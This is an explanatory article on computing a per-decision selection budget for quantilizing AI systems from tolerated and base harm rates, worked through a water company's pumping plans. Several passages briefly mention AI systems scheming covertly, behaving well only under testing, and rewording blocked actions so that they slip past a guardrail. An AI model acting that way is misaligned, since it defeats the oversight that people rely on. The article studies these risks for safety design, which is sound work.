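# Calculating a Per-Decision Selection Budget from Tolerated and Base Harm Rates

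## Selection from a base distribution and how it is measured in bits

A selection budget limits how selective an AI system may be when it picks one action out of many. The limit is needed because a system searching for the best-scoring action sometimes finds one that scores well for a bad reason, and a more thorough search makes this more likely. The budget depends on two probabilities. The base harm rate, p, is the chance that an action causes a particular harm when the system takes an ordinary action at random. The tolerated harm rate, τ (tau), is the highest chance of that harm that the people responsible will accept for one decision. The further τ is above p, the more selection the system may use. Selection is measured in bits, and each additional bit halves the share of actions the system may still choose from.

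### Ordinary plans and the score that ranks them

Suppose a town's water company asks an AI system for an operating plan that would reduce what it spends on electricity for its pumps. A careful human engineer with the same brief might write many different plans. Most would move some pumping to the night, when power is cheap, some would replace a worn pump, and a few would do something odd. The probabilities that the engineer would write each possible plan form a base distribution, P, which is the distribution of actions, trusted to a known degree, from which the system draws candidates before any selection. A language model trained on engineers' plans could stand in for the engineer, provided someone had checked how closely its plans match theirs. Each act of drawing from P and selecting counts as one decision, whether the thing selected is a single action, an answer or, as here, a whole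 plan.

We can trust P even if some of its plans are unsafe, as long as we have grounds for a limit on their share, say that no more than one plan in 20,000 would let dirty water into the mains. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, compares this to a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who picks blindly will almost certainly get a good apple without inspecting any.

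Picking a plan at random from P is about as safe and as useful as hiring the engineer. To do better, the system needs a score to rank the plans, and the obvious one here is the forecast saving on the electricity bill. But a plan can score very well by pumping so little at night that pressure in the mains drops, which can let groundwater seep in through cracks in the pipes. *New paper*, an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, describes the same problem on a larger scale, in a system tasked with making money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

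The company should add water quality to the score, but Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, explain why such repairs eventually stop working. "Harm" is vague, and whether an action is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, so designers use proxies that they can define and measure. A proxy may match people's judgement of harm closely in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target". A low bill is a fair sign of a well-run network among ordinary pumping plans, since leaks and worn pumps waste power, but the very lowest bills are more likely to mean that the water has stopped moving. *Embedded Agency* raises the worse possibility that a search for the single highest score could easily select an adversarial strategy,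 since a large and rich enough space of options is bound to contain some.

### The quantilizer

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent that uses the score without fully maximizing it. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility (the score an action would earn on average, given uncertainty about its results) and takes a random action from the top fraction q. When q is 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer, which always takes the best-scoring action.

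The fraction q refers to probability. Suppose the engineer would write only four plans, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, in order of rising forecast saving. A quantilizer with q = 20% keeps the two best plans, which together make up exactly 20% of the distribution, and multiplies their probabilities by five, giving 75% for the third plan and 25% for the fourth. With q = 10%, it keeps the fourth plan's full 5% and 5 percentage points of the third plan's 15%, so it takes each plan half the time. In each case, the new probabilities form the selected distribution, Q, which is the distribution of the action the system takes.

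At q = 10%, the fourth plan's probability rises from 5% to 50%, a tenfold increase, which is the largest this setting allows for any plan. A maximizer would always choose the fourth plan, multiplying its probability by twenty. The difference is modest with four plans, but in a realistic distribution the top-scoring plan might be one that an engineer would write once in a billion tries. A maximizer would always choose that plan, multiplying its probability by a billion.

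Taylor's result about harm, as MIRI reports it, has the same form. The expected cost of relying on a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% is at most 10 times that of relying on the base distribution, and for the top 1% it is at most 100 times. This holds even if nobody has listed the costs beforehand. MIRI gives the example of a system that looks for ways to cut cancer rates. It could succeed by giving people some other terminal illness first, and an imperfect score might rank that plan highly, but a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it if the base distribution gives it a very low probability.

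Quantilizing is a version of satisficing, the older idea of settling for any action that is good enough. A well-known flaw of plain satisficing is that an agent can reach its threshold by building a maximizer and handing it the job. A quantilizer can avoid this because its chance of choosing that action depends on how often the action appears in the base distribution, and it should hardly ever appear in a distribution of pumping plans by careful engineers.

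Quantilization therefore depends on the base distribution, as Taylor acknowledged. MIRI's announcement warns that the method is no "magic bullet", that it depends strongly on how designers specify the distribution, and that it behaves poorly in repeated games and where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. *Embedded Agency* calls the approach appealing but asks where trusted distributions would come from, how to estimate their expected error (which corresponds to p), and how to choose an acceptable level of risk (which corresponds to τ).

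### Counting selection in bits

Fractions such as 1/1024 are awkward to compare and combine, so it is easier to count halvings, each of which is one bit. Choosing from the top fraction q = 2^-b of the base distribution uses b = log2(1/q) bits of selection.

| Share of the base distribution kept | Bits of selection | Plans left out of 1,024 equally likely ones | Largest factor by which any event can become more likely |
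|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 512 | 2 |
| Top 1/8 | 3 | 128 | 8 |
| Top 1/1024 | 10 | 1 | 1,024 |

The number of bits can be fractional. For example, selecting the top 1% is about 6.6 bits of selection. Other selection methods, such as best-of-n (drawing n candidates and keeping the one with the highest score), require their own conversions to bits.

The idea of measuring optimization in bits comes from *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. His method uses the outcome a process achieved, a preference ordering over outcomes, and a measure of the space of possible outcomes, which can be a simple count if the space is finite. The fraction of the space taken up by outcomes ranked at least as high as the achieved one measures how small a target the process hit. The base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal is the amount of optimization in bits.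 An outcome in the top millionth represents about 20 bits, and one in the top trillionth about 40.

Yudkowsky's measure applies to a result already obtained, while a selection budget constrains the rule for choosing beforehand, and the two numbers differ slightly. A quantilizer with a budget of 3 bits picks at random within the top 1/8, so its choice always scores at least 3 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, and about 4.4 on average in a large distribution without ties. It will occasionally pick the top-ranked plan, but the guarantee still holds because it concerns how often the rule picks each plan.

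A budget also has to measure selection among plans, whereas Yudkowsky's basic measure covers selection among outcomes. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not come up heads on its next toss. Half of the outcomes satisfy this goal, so the AI can never exert more than about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a structure around the sun to power its search for proof that the coin is gone. This seems to be a valid objection to using one bit as a measure of what the AI did to the world. The post's sixth point addresses the problem by extending the measure to how improbably good a plan is relative to all possible plans. Among the plans a careful person would write for influencing a coin toss, building a structure around the sun is extremely rare, and a rule with a one-bit budget can at most double its tiny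 probability.

Another reader complained that the measure ignores effort. Only two strings of ten million binary digits have every digit the same, so writing one represents 9,999,999 bits of optimization, yet a few lines of code can do it. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song represents fewer bits but is far harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for somebody who could only try strings at random, and that human impressions of difficulty need a more complicated measure. The complaint matters little for a selection budget, because the chance of harm depends on how far Q has moved from P. A system that finds a top-1% plan in a millisecond has moved Q as far as one that takes a week to find it.

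The choice of base distribution matters a great deal. Yudkowsky notes that randomly reordering the letters in a book would take far more than a trillion tries to equal Shakespeare. Random typing would be similarly unlikely to produce a sensible pumping plan. If the base distribution is instead the plans that engineers write, getting a sensible plan requires no selection, and the few bits in the budget all go toward selecting a plan that is better than usual.

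### Where the calculation fits in guaranteed-safe AI

Some harms are clear enough for a designer to rule out directly, so the budget does not have to cover them. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for ruling out such harms with mathematical assurance, and Dalrymple and colleagues define it by three components. The world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings; for the water company, this would be a hydraulic simulation of the pipes. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable, such as keeping the pressure at every tap above a set minimum. The verifier checks the system or its output against both, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

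A specification can itself contain a tolerated rate. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unhurt had it done nothing. Ammann's May 2026 thesis for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, keeps specifications of this form, but puts less weight on international agreement to run powerful AI only behind checks against such specifications and more on tools for verification. Ammann also observes that as verification scales up, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to audit.

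A selection budget is for the harms that the verifier's rules miss. The pressure rule removes every plan that would leave too little pressure in the mains, to the extent that the simulation is accurate. But if nobody wrote a rule about surges, a plan that switches the pumps so abruptly that surges crack old pipes can still pass. The relevant base harm rate, p, is therefore the rate among plans that pass. Suppose that 50 plans in a million would contaminate the water, and that the verifier rejects 200,000 of the million, including 42 of the 50. Eight harmful plans remain among 800,000, so p falls from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000. If the verifier had instead rejected 200,000 harmless plans and no harmful ones, p would have risen to one in 16,000.

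Errors in the world model also count toward p, because a proof holds only relative to that model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved to satisfy the specification will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million and ten steps, the chance of failure could be as high as about one in 100,000, which equals all of p in the example.

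Dalrymple and colleagues also want it to be possible to satisfy a specification completely, so that optimisation can stop there. Saving on an electricity bill has no such stopping point, because there is usually a slightly cheaper plan, so the budget has to set a limit. If the system selects from the passing plans with b bits, and b ≤ log2(τ/p), then the probability that the selected plan does the harm is at most τ. Suppose the water company will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of the harm. Then τ/p is 100, log2(100) is about 6.6, and the system may pick at random from the top 1% of passing plans, which is 8,000 of the 800,000. Even if all eight harmful plans were among those 8,000, a random pick would select one of them with probability 1 in 1,000.

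## Why selecting the top 2^-b multiplies any probability by at most 2^b

The water company can rely on its figure of 1 in 1,000 because picking at random from the top 1% of plans makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was before. In general, picking at random from the top 2^-b makes no plan more than 2^b times as likely, whatever the score measures and whichever plans are harmful.

### The proof

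Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, Q(a) its probability after selection, and q = 2^-b the fraction that the quantilizer keeps.

Suppose first that the kept actions fill the top fraction exactly. Their base probabilities add up to q, and the quantilizer divides each by q so that the new probabilities add up to 1. A kept action therefore has Q(a) = P(a)/q, and a rejected action has Q(a) = 0. In both cases, Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q = 2^b P(a).

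Usually one action straddles the cut-off, as the engineer's third plan did at q = 10%, and only part of its probability fits in the top q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the limit for this action too. The room left for it is at most P(a), because otherwise the whole action would have fitted. Q(a) is that room divided by q, so it is at most P(a)/q.

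Now let A be any set of harmful actions. Adding up the limits for its members gives

Q(A) = Σ Q(a) ≤ Σ P(a)/q = 2^b P(A), with both sums over the actions in A.

The 2^b bound holds for every harm at once, whatever its base rate. If one plan in 100,000 would contaminate the water and one in 5,000 would flood a street, then 3 bits of selection raise these chances to at most 8 in 100,000 and 8 in 5,000.

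Ties need some care, especially if the scores are round numbers. Carey lets the designer put tied actions in any order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) instead divides the remaining probability among actions tied at the cut-off in proportion to their base probabilities. Suppose two plans tie for the largest saving, and the engineer would write one of them 24.9% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. With 3 bits, the quantilizer keeps the top 12.5% of the distribution. Proportional sharing gives the rare plan a probability of 0.4%, four times what it had. Under an arbitrary order, the rare plan gets 0.8% if it comes first, which is exactly the eightfold limit, and nothing if it comes second. Both methods stay within that limit, but tossing a coin between the two plans does not, because it raises the rare plan's probability to 50%, 500 times its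 original value.

A similar mistake is to drop an action because only part of it fits. In the four-plan example at q = 10%, dropping the third plan would leave only the fourth, whose probability would rise twentyfold instead of tenfold. Keeping the whole third plan would be safe, because the kept fraction would be 20% and no probability would rise more than fivefold.

### How close the harm comes to the limit

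Suppose the engineer is equally likely to write any of 1,024 plans, one of which would crack old pipes with pressure surges. The system picks at random from the 64 plans with the largest forecast savings. These are the top 1/16, which is 4 bits of selection, so the chance of cracked pipes is at most 16/1,024, or 1/64.

If the harmful plan is among the 64, the system picks it with probability 1/64, which is exactly the limit. If the plan ranks lower, its probability falls to zero. If its rank is random, it has a 1/16 chance of being among the 64 and then a 1/64 chance of being picked, for a total probability of 1/1,024. So selecting by a score unrelated to the harm doesn't change the harm rate on average.

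Most real cases lie between these. If a share s of the harmful probability lies inside the kept fraction, then Q(A) = 2^b × s × P(A). With eight harmful plans among the 1,024 and two of them in the top 64, s is 1/4, so the chance of harm rises by a factor of 4, from 1/128 to 1/32. The bound is tight when s is 1 and gets looser as s falls.

A designer who knew s could allow more selection, but s is hard to know. The company could check how its score ranks the harmful plans it has already found, but there will be few of them, and plans nobody has recognised as harmful may rank differently. There is also reason to expect a high s. The surge plan might save money because it switches the pumps abruptly to catch the cheapest minutes of the night, and Goodhart's law gives reason to expect more such cases near the top of the ranking. s can also change with the number of bits. If the surge plan ranks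 tenth, its probability is 1/64 at 4 bits and 1/16 at 6 bits, then zero at 7 bits, when only eight plans remain. It would be unwise to add bits in the hope of excluding the harmful plan, since it may rank first.

Without evidence about s, it is safest to assume that s is 1. The bound is then 2^b P(A), which is useful only when it is below 1. If one plan in ten is harmful, 4 bits of selection give a bound of 1.6, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1.

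### From probabilities to costs

Some harms are worse than others, and a risky plan may cause harm only some of the time. The proof can handle both if each action has a cost c(a) that is never negative. Multiplying Q(a) ≤ 2^b P(a) by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ 2^b E_P[c],

where E_P[c] is the average cost of an action from the base distribution and E_Q[c] is the average cost after selection. If the engineer's plans lead to £500 of pipe repairs on average, then plans selected with 4 bits lead to at most £8,000 on average.

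The bound on events is the special case in which c(a) is 1 for harmful actions and 0 for all others. It is more realistic to let c(a) be the probability that action a causes the harm, since even a violent surge will not crack a pipe every time. The base harm rate p is then the average of c(a) over the base distribution, and the harm rate after selection is at most 2^b p.

Taylor gives a broader example of a cost function. It measures how much worse an action leaves things than doing nothing would have, judged by what the designers truly value, and is zero if the action leaves things better. Nobody could write this function down, but the bound still applies to it.

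An average cost doesn't show how the cost is spread. An average repair cost of £8,000 could mean £8,000 every time or a 1 in 1,000 chance of an £8 million disaster. If the company cares about the disaster in particular, it should treat the disaster as an event with its own tolerated rate.

### Why a quantilizer gets the most from a given limit

Taylor proved that no selection rule can make an action more than 2^b times as likely as it is under the base distribution and still keep average cost within 2^b times the base level for every non-negative cost function.

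Suppose a rule takes some action a* with probability Q(a*) greater than P(a*)/q. Consider the cost function that assigns 1/P(a*) to a* and 0 to every other action. The average cost under the base distribution is P(a*) × 1/P(a*) = 1. The average cost under the rule is Q(a*)/P(a*), which is more than 1/q, so the rule violates the guarantee for this cost function.

Leaving every other action's probability unchanged would not help, because all of the harm might come from a*. The guarantee for any selection method therefore depends on the maximum probability ratio, which is the largest value of Q(a)/P(a) over all actions. The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the relevant number of bits.

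According to Taylor, when no action a may have probability above P(a)/q, the rule with the highest expected score gives the best action as much probability as its limit allows, then the second best, and so on until the total reaches 1. A quantilizer follows this rule. Any other rule gives some probability to a worse action while a better one is still below its limit, so moving probability from the worse to the better would raise the expected score.

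The engineer's four plans illustrate this. With q = 20%, the limits for the third and fourth plans are 75% and 25%, which already add up to 100%. Suppose the four plans would save £10,000, £20,000, £40,000 and £100,000. The quantilizer would save £55,000 on average, compared with £22,000 for a plan straight from the engineer. A rule that moved 15 percentage points from the third plan to the second would stay within every limit but save only £52,000 on average. According to MIRI's summary of the result, quantilization is optimal among strategies that are low-cost in this sense.

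The result depends on the company knowing nothing about the cost function. If it knew that a plan's cost could never exceed a certain sum, or that costs were spread evenly over similar plans, another rule might save more money at the same risk.

### What the proof assumes about actions and the world

The system must take only actions that the base distribution could produce, so Q(a) must be zero wherever P(a) is zero. A quantilizer meets this condition automatically, but a small addition to it may not. Suppose the system picks one of the engineer's plans and then adjusts the pump timings to save another £200. The engineer might never have written the adjusted plan, in which case the base harm rate would contain no information about it. Carey proves that the possible hidden loss is unbounded for any rule that gives some probability to an action outside the human demonstrations, because that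 action could have a loss of any size without changing the average loss in the demonstrations.

The problem is worse when actions vary continuously. A pump can run at any speed in a range, so the probability that an engineer would choose any one exact speed is zero. Carey found that published methods for combining imitation with optimization mostly maximize a weighted sum of the two. If such a method settles on one exact action in a continuous space, its hidden loss has no limit, however heavily it weights imitation. A quantilizer avoids this because it picks at random from a region that contains a fraction q of the base distribution.

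The bound also assumes that an action's consequences depend only on the action, not on the fact that an AI system selected it. Suppose one plan in 1,000 contains a dangerous surge, and a shift supervisor who reads every plan catches nine out of ten of these. The base harm rate is then 1 in 10,000. If the supervisor comes to trust the system and catches only half of the dangerous plans, the same plans cause harm at a rate of 1 in 2,000 before any selection. A company that still used the old rate would set its selection budget log2(5), or about 2.3, bits too high.

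Scoring has to be harmless too. If the company measured savings by trying each candidate plan on the real network, a plan could crack a pipe before the system rejected it.

A score that uses information the engineer lacked when writing the plans, such as tonight's forecast of water demand, is less of a problem. For any given forecast, selection makes no plan more than 2^b times as likely as it was, so the limit also holds on average across forecasts. But the proof covers only one decision, and harm that depends on a combination of decisions needs a separate calculation.

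### Hidden effects that can be good as well as bad

The cost version of the bound fails if c(a) can be negative, meaning that the effects the score leaves out can include benefits. For example, some of the engineer's plans might keep a reservoir full enough for fighting fires, which the score omits because it covers only electricity. The company's records may show only the net result of such benefits and the hidden harms, and selection can change a net result by far more than a factor of 2^b.

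Suppose half of the engineer's plans have a hidden loss of £1 million and the other half a hidden benefit of £1 million, so the average hidden effect is zero. The top 1/16 by forecast saving might consist entirely of plans with the loss, and selecting from it would then cost the company £1 million every time. Multiplying the net average by 16 still gives zero, so a bound based on it would miss this loss. The bound on losses alone still holds. Losses average £500,000 under the base distribution, so they can average at most £8 million after selection, but someone who knew only the net average could not calculate this limit.

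Taylor worried that ordinary actions might often be like this because of butterfly effects, in which small causes have large consequences much later. Most human actions might turn out either very good or very bad in the long run, and a far more capable system might be able to predict which. An ordinary action's high expected harm would then be offset by an equally high expected benefit, and a quantilizer could lose the benefit while keeping most of the harm. Taylor left open how serious this is in practice.

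Carey worked out how the guarantee changes with the range of possible hidden effects. He defines an action's true value as its score plus an implicit reward, which covers everything the score omits. He assumes the demonstrations are good enough that their average implicit reward is at least −k, and looks for the rule with the best guaranteed performance.

| Possible hidden effects of an action | Rule with the best guarantee |
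|---|---|
| Losses of any size, benefits up to a known cap | A quantilizer |
| Losses up to a known cap, benefits of any size | Either the maximizer or the base distribution itself |
| Losses and benefits of any size | The base distribution itself |

When there are no hidden benefits, the average hidden loss after selection is at most k/q, as in the cost version. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to c, the limit rises to k/q + c(1 − q)/q. This follows from applying the ordinary bound to the amount by which each action falls short of the best possible benefit, which is never negative. With k at £500 and 4 bits of selection, the limit is £8,000 without hidden benefits. Allowing for benefits of up to £10,000 raises it to £158,000, even if hardly any plan has them.

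Without a cap, even slight selection removes the guarantee. Any rule that differs from the base distribution takes some action more often and another less often. Carey assigns a large hidden loss to the first and a large hidden benefit to the second, which cancel in the base distribution but not after selection. Suppose the engineer would write two plans equally often and the system picks them 60% and 40% of the time, which uses only about 0.26 bits. If the first plan has a hidden loss of £10 million and the second an equal hidden benefit, the average goes from zero to a loss of £2 million. Larger sums could make the average loss arbitrarily large.

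These are worst cases, and Carey's experimental results did not follow them closely. Carey built quantilizers by training neural networks to copy only the higher-scoring human demonstrations in three simulated tasks: driving a car out of a valley, making a one-legged robot hop forward and playing pinball. In all three, a system trained to maximize the flawed score did well on that score and badly at the real task. Only pinball had a guarantee, since its one hidden effect was a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation at pinball and in the valley. Their clear success was with the hopping robot, where the strictest quantilizer, with q at 1%, did much better than imitation. The pinball result is consistent with the theorem, which limits the hidden loss but does not guarantee an improvement. The networks also only approximated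 Q, since they learned from 380 recorded games.

The bound on an event's probability holds even when plans have hidden benefits, because a probability cannot be negative. A plan that would contaminate the water counts fully towards p, whatever good it does elsewhere, and selection multiplies the chance of contamination by at most 2^b. A selection budget therefore uses a harm rate and not an average of good and bad effects. Large hidden losses still affect the budget, but explicitly, through p. In the example where half of the plans lose £1 million, the base rate of that loss is 1/2, so one bit of selection raises the upper limit on its probability to 1.

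The bound also applies to the loss of a benefit, but it is useful only if nearly all ordinary actions have the benefit. If 99% of the engineer's plans keep the reservoir full, then 1% fail to, and 4 bits of selection raise that to at most 16%. If only 30% of the plans keep the reservoir full, the limit on failure is above 100%, and the system might never choose a plan that keeps it full. The company would then have to add the reservoir to the score or make it a requirement for every plan.

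## Solving for the number of bits

After b bits of selection, the chance of harm is at most 2^b p. The decision therefore stays within its tolerated rate if 2^b p ≤ τ. Dividing both sides by p and taking base-2 logarithms gives the selection budget:

b ≤ log2(τ/p).

The same limit, expressed as the fraction kept, is q ≥ p/τ. For the water company, a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000 meant keeping at least the top 1% of plans.

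Any rounding should be towards fewer bits. The company's budget is about 6.64 bits, so a system that works only in whole bits should use 6, which keeps the top 1/64 and limits the harm to 0.64 in 1,000. Seven bits would allow up to 1.28 in 1,000, which is 28% above the tolerated rate. If the system keeps a whole number of plans, it should round that number up. One per cent of 1,024 plans is 10.24, so it should keep 11.

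### A factor of ten is worth 3.32 bits

The budget equals log2(τ) − log2(p), so doubling τ or halving p adds exactly one bit. Multiplying τ by 10 or dividing p by 10 adds log2(10), or about 3.32 bits. The table gives three examples, with bits rounded to the nearest hundredth.

| Base harm rate p | Tolerated harm rate τ | τ/p | Budget in bits | What the system may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 1,000 | 9.97 | Pick at random from the top 0.1% |
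| 10^-5 | 10^-4 | 10 | 3.32 | Pick at random from the top 10% |
| 10^-3 | 10^-4 | 1/10 | −3.32 | Nothing: the base distribution already breaks the limit tenfold |

The strictest tolerated rate in the table has the largest budget because only the ratio of the two rates matters. The budget depends on the logarithm of that ratio, so it changes slowly. Making the base distribution ten times safer would add only 3.32 bits, and an estimate of p that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the budget by one bit.

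The budget is very large when a harm is extremely rare under the base distribution. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use the same inequality to limit copying. Their base distribution is a model trained without access to a copyrighted work, and the harm is an output substantially similar to that work. They expect the chance of accidental similarity to shrink exponentially with the length of the output. Suppose such a model gives each successive word of a 50-word poem a probability of 1/16. It then writes the whole poem with probability 2^-200, and a tolerated rate of one in a million leaves a budget of about 180 bits. The water company cannot expect a budget that large, because a single badly timed pump could crack a pipe, while copying a poem takes a long run of unlikely choices.

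Vyas and colleagues leave the acceptable number of bits to whoever applies their definition and note that it would differ between poems and images. Choosing a tolerated harm rate and estimating the base rate would determine this number.

### Budgets that are zero, negative or unlimited

If p equals τ, the budget is log2(1) = 0. The system may then take a plan at random from the base distribution, but it may not use the score.

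No quantilizer can meet a negative budget. A budget of minus 3.32 bits would mean keeping ten times the whole distribution. A score that happened to favour safe plans might lower the harm rate, but the bound does not guarantee this. The company has to find a safer base distribution, accept a higher rate of harm, or act less often. If the system in the table's last row carried out one drawn plan in ten and otherwise did nothing, its harm rate per decision would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

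*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) also relies on the option to do nothing. Its method combines several models when nobody knows which of them are safe. In each round, the algorithm draws a candidate from one model at random and is likely to accept it only if enough of the other models could have produced it with a similar probability. After R rounds without an acceptance, it abstains, which counts as safe. The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times p, the average chance for the safest models, so R can be as large as τ/p. If p is 1 in 1,000,000 and τ is 1 in 10,000, the algorithm may run for 100 rounds, which corresponds to 6.64 bits. These bits are used to reduce abstentions rather than to improve scores. If each round has a 5% chance of an acceptance, the algorithm abstains about 60% of the time with 10 rounds, but only 0.6% of the time with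 100.

Abstaining does not make the plans that the system does carry out any less dangerous, so a company that keeps asking until it gets a plan gains nothing. Abstaining is also safe only when doing nothing is safe, and a town's pumps, for example, have to run on some plan.

When p is close to 1, the bound barely restricts harm. If p is 0.9, about 0.15 bits of selection are enough to raise the upper limit to 1. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains a copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. Even a model that never trained on the text will probably comply, so the bound does little to limit copying. They find this reasonable, since a word processor also reproduces text that someone pastes into it. That comparison would be less reassuring if someone asked the water company's system for a plan that cracks pipes.

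The base rate p can also depend heavily on the request. Suppose the engineer's plans contaminate the water 1 time in 1,000 on storm nights and 1 time in 100,000 on other nights, and one night in 100 is stormy. The average rate is about 2 in 100,000, so with τ at 1 in 1,000, the budget is about 5.65 bits. Selecting with that many bits on a storm night could raise the chance of contamination to 5%. The limit would still hold on average, but if the company wants it to hold every night, the budget on storm nights is zero. The guarantees for copyright protection and consensus sampling therefore apply to each prompt separately.

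The formula needs a positive upper limit on p that the evidence supports, because setting p to zero makes the budget unlimited. An unlimited budget would be correct if p really were zero, since every plan the base distribution could produce would be safe. But a claim that p is zero usually means that somebody looked for harmful plans and found none. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, a review of 10,000 plans would find no harmful plan about 61% of the time. A language model that samples from its full distribution also gives every possible text a nonzero probability.

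### Several kinds of harm

If a decision could cause several kinds of harm, each has its own budget, and the system must stay within the smallest. Suppose contamination has a base rate of 10^-9 and a tolerated rate of 10^-7, which allows 6.64 bits. Flooding a street has a base rate of 10^-3 and a tolerated rate of 10^-2, which allows 3.32 bits. The system may therefore use 3.32 bits, a limit set by the less serious harm. At that setting, the chance of contamination is at most 10^-8, a tenth of the tolerated rate.

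To increase the budget, the company would do better to reduce floods than contamination. Making floods ten times rarer would double the budget from 3.32 bits to 6.64, while the same reduction in contamination would leave it unchanged.

Sometimes the limit is on the total chance of several harms. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for an AI coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case limits the chance of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000. It splits this equally between mistakes and scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own aims, so the limit for each is 1 in 40,000.

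An equal split is simple, but it can waste some of the budget. Suppose these limits applied to one decision, with a base rate of 1 in 400,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40 million for scheming. The separate budgets would be 3.32 and 9.97 bits, so the system could use 3.32. If the company instead treated either harm as a single event, it would add the base rates and get

b ≤ log2(τ/(p1 + p2)),

which is about 4.31 bits. It would get the same answer by dividing the total in proportion to the base rates. With n kinds of harm, an equal split can cost up to log2(n) bits, which is one bit for two kinds and three bits for eight.

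There can still be good reasons to fix the shares in advance. The RobotCorp case leaves mistakes to a separate safety case, and its writer needs a target that does not change whenever someone revises the scheming estimate. The company might also want a stricter limit on one harm because its consequences would be worse.

### A limit on average cost

The same rearrangement works for costs. If L is the highest average cost that the company will accept, and E_P[c] is the average under the base distribution, then

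b ≤ log2(L/E_P[c]).

The engineer's plans led to £500 of pipe repairs on average. If the company would accept £4,000, the ratio is 8 and the budget is 3 bits. The units cancel, so the company could measure harm in pounds, hours without water or any other quantity that is never negative. It can then compare this budget with those for particular harms and use the smallest.

The possibility of hidden benefits shrinks the budget sharply. Carey's limit on the average hidden loss was k/q + h(1 − q)/q, where k is the limit on the average loss under the base distribution and h is the largest hidden benefit an action can have. Requiring this to be at most L and solving for q gives q ≥ (k + h)/(L + h), or

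b ≤ log2((L + h)/(k + h)).

With k at £500, L at £4,000 and no hidden benefits, the budget is again 3 bits. If a plan could have a hidden benefit of up to £10,000, the budget falls to about 0.42 bits, and the system has to keep the top 75% of plans.

### Filtering before selecting

A company with too small a budget can remove harmful actions from the base distribution before selecting, as the water company's verifier did. Let m be the share of harmful probability that a filter misses, and r the share of all probability that it rejects. The system redraws from the base distribution until a plan passes, so the probabilities of the passing plans must be scaled up by 1/(1 − r) to add up to 1. The new base harm rate is

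p' = m p/(1 − r),

and the budget changes by log2((1 − r)/m) bits.

| Harmful actions missed (m) | All actions rejected (r) | Change in the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | +6.63 bits |
| 1% | 50% | +5.64 bits |
| 10% | 10% | +3.17 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | −1.32 bits |

A filter that misses 1% of harmful actions adds nearly log2(100) = 6.64 bits to the budget if it rejects few other actions. This would raise the budget of −3.32 bits in the earlier table to about 3.3 bits. Rejecting half of all actions reduces the gain by one bit, which may be acceptable in exchange for a low miss rate. A filter helps only if it passes a smaller share of harmful actions than of all actions.

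The filter should run before the selection. Suppose a system picks at random from the top 1% of a million plans, which is 10,000 plans, and draws again from the same 10,000 whenever the filter rejects its pick. If the filter would reject 9,000 of them, the system is really choosing among 1,000. A harmful plan that the filter misses in that group is then 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a random draw from the full million, although the company thinks it has allowed a factor of 100. If the filter had first removed those 9,000 plans, 991,000 would remain and the top 1% would contain 9,910, which keeps the factor at about 100. The order matters in practice because, by Goodhart's law, the plans near the top of the ranking are the ones a good filter is most likely to reject.

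The order does not matter if the system does nothing after a rejection, because there is no scaling up and the harm rate is at most 2^b m p in either case.

The formula for p' also assumes that each redraw comes from the same base distribution. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, includes a guardrail that checks each proposed action and blocks those it classes as unsafe or unrelated to the task. The agent then receives a short explanation and proposes a revised action. Because the explanation influences the revision, the revised action comes from a new distribution. It may be safer, or it may be much the same action in a form that passes the check, so its harm rate must be measured separately.

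### Rejecting candidates by their estimated harm

Nobody can list every harmful plan, so a filter usually has to estimate how dangerous each candidate is. Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, argues for making this estimate case by case while the system runs. Tests before deployment cover only some cases, and an AI system might recognise them and behave well only while being tested.

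In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a filter that rejects any candidate whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. The estimate comes from many theories of how the world works, each weighted by its initial plausibility and how well it fits the data. An average over the theories could be too low if the correct one is in a minority, so the filter uses the highest probability of harm that any credible theory gives. A theory is credible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.

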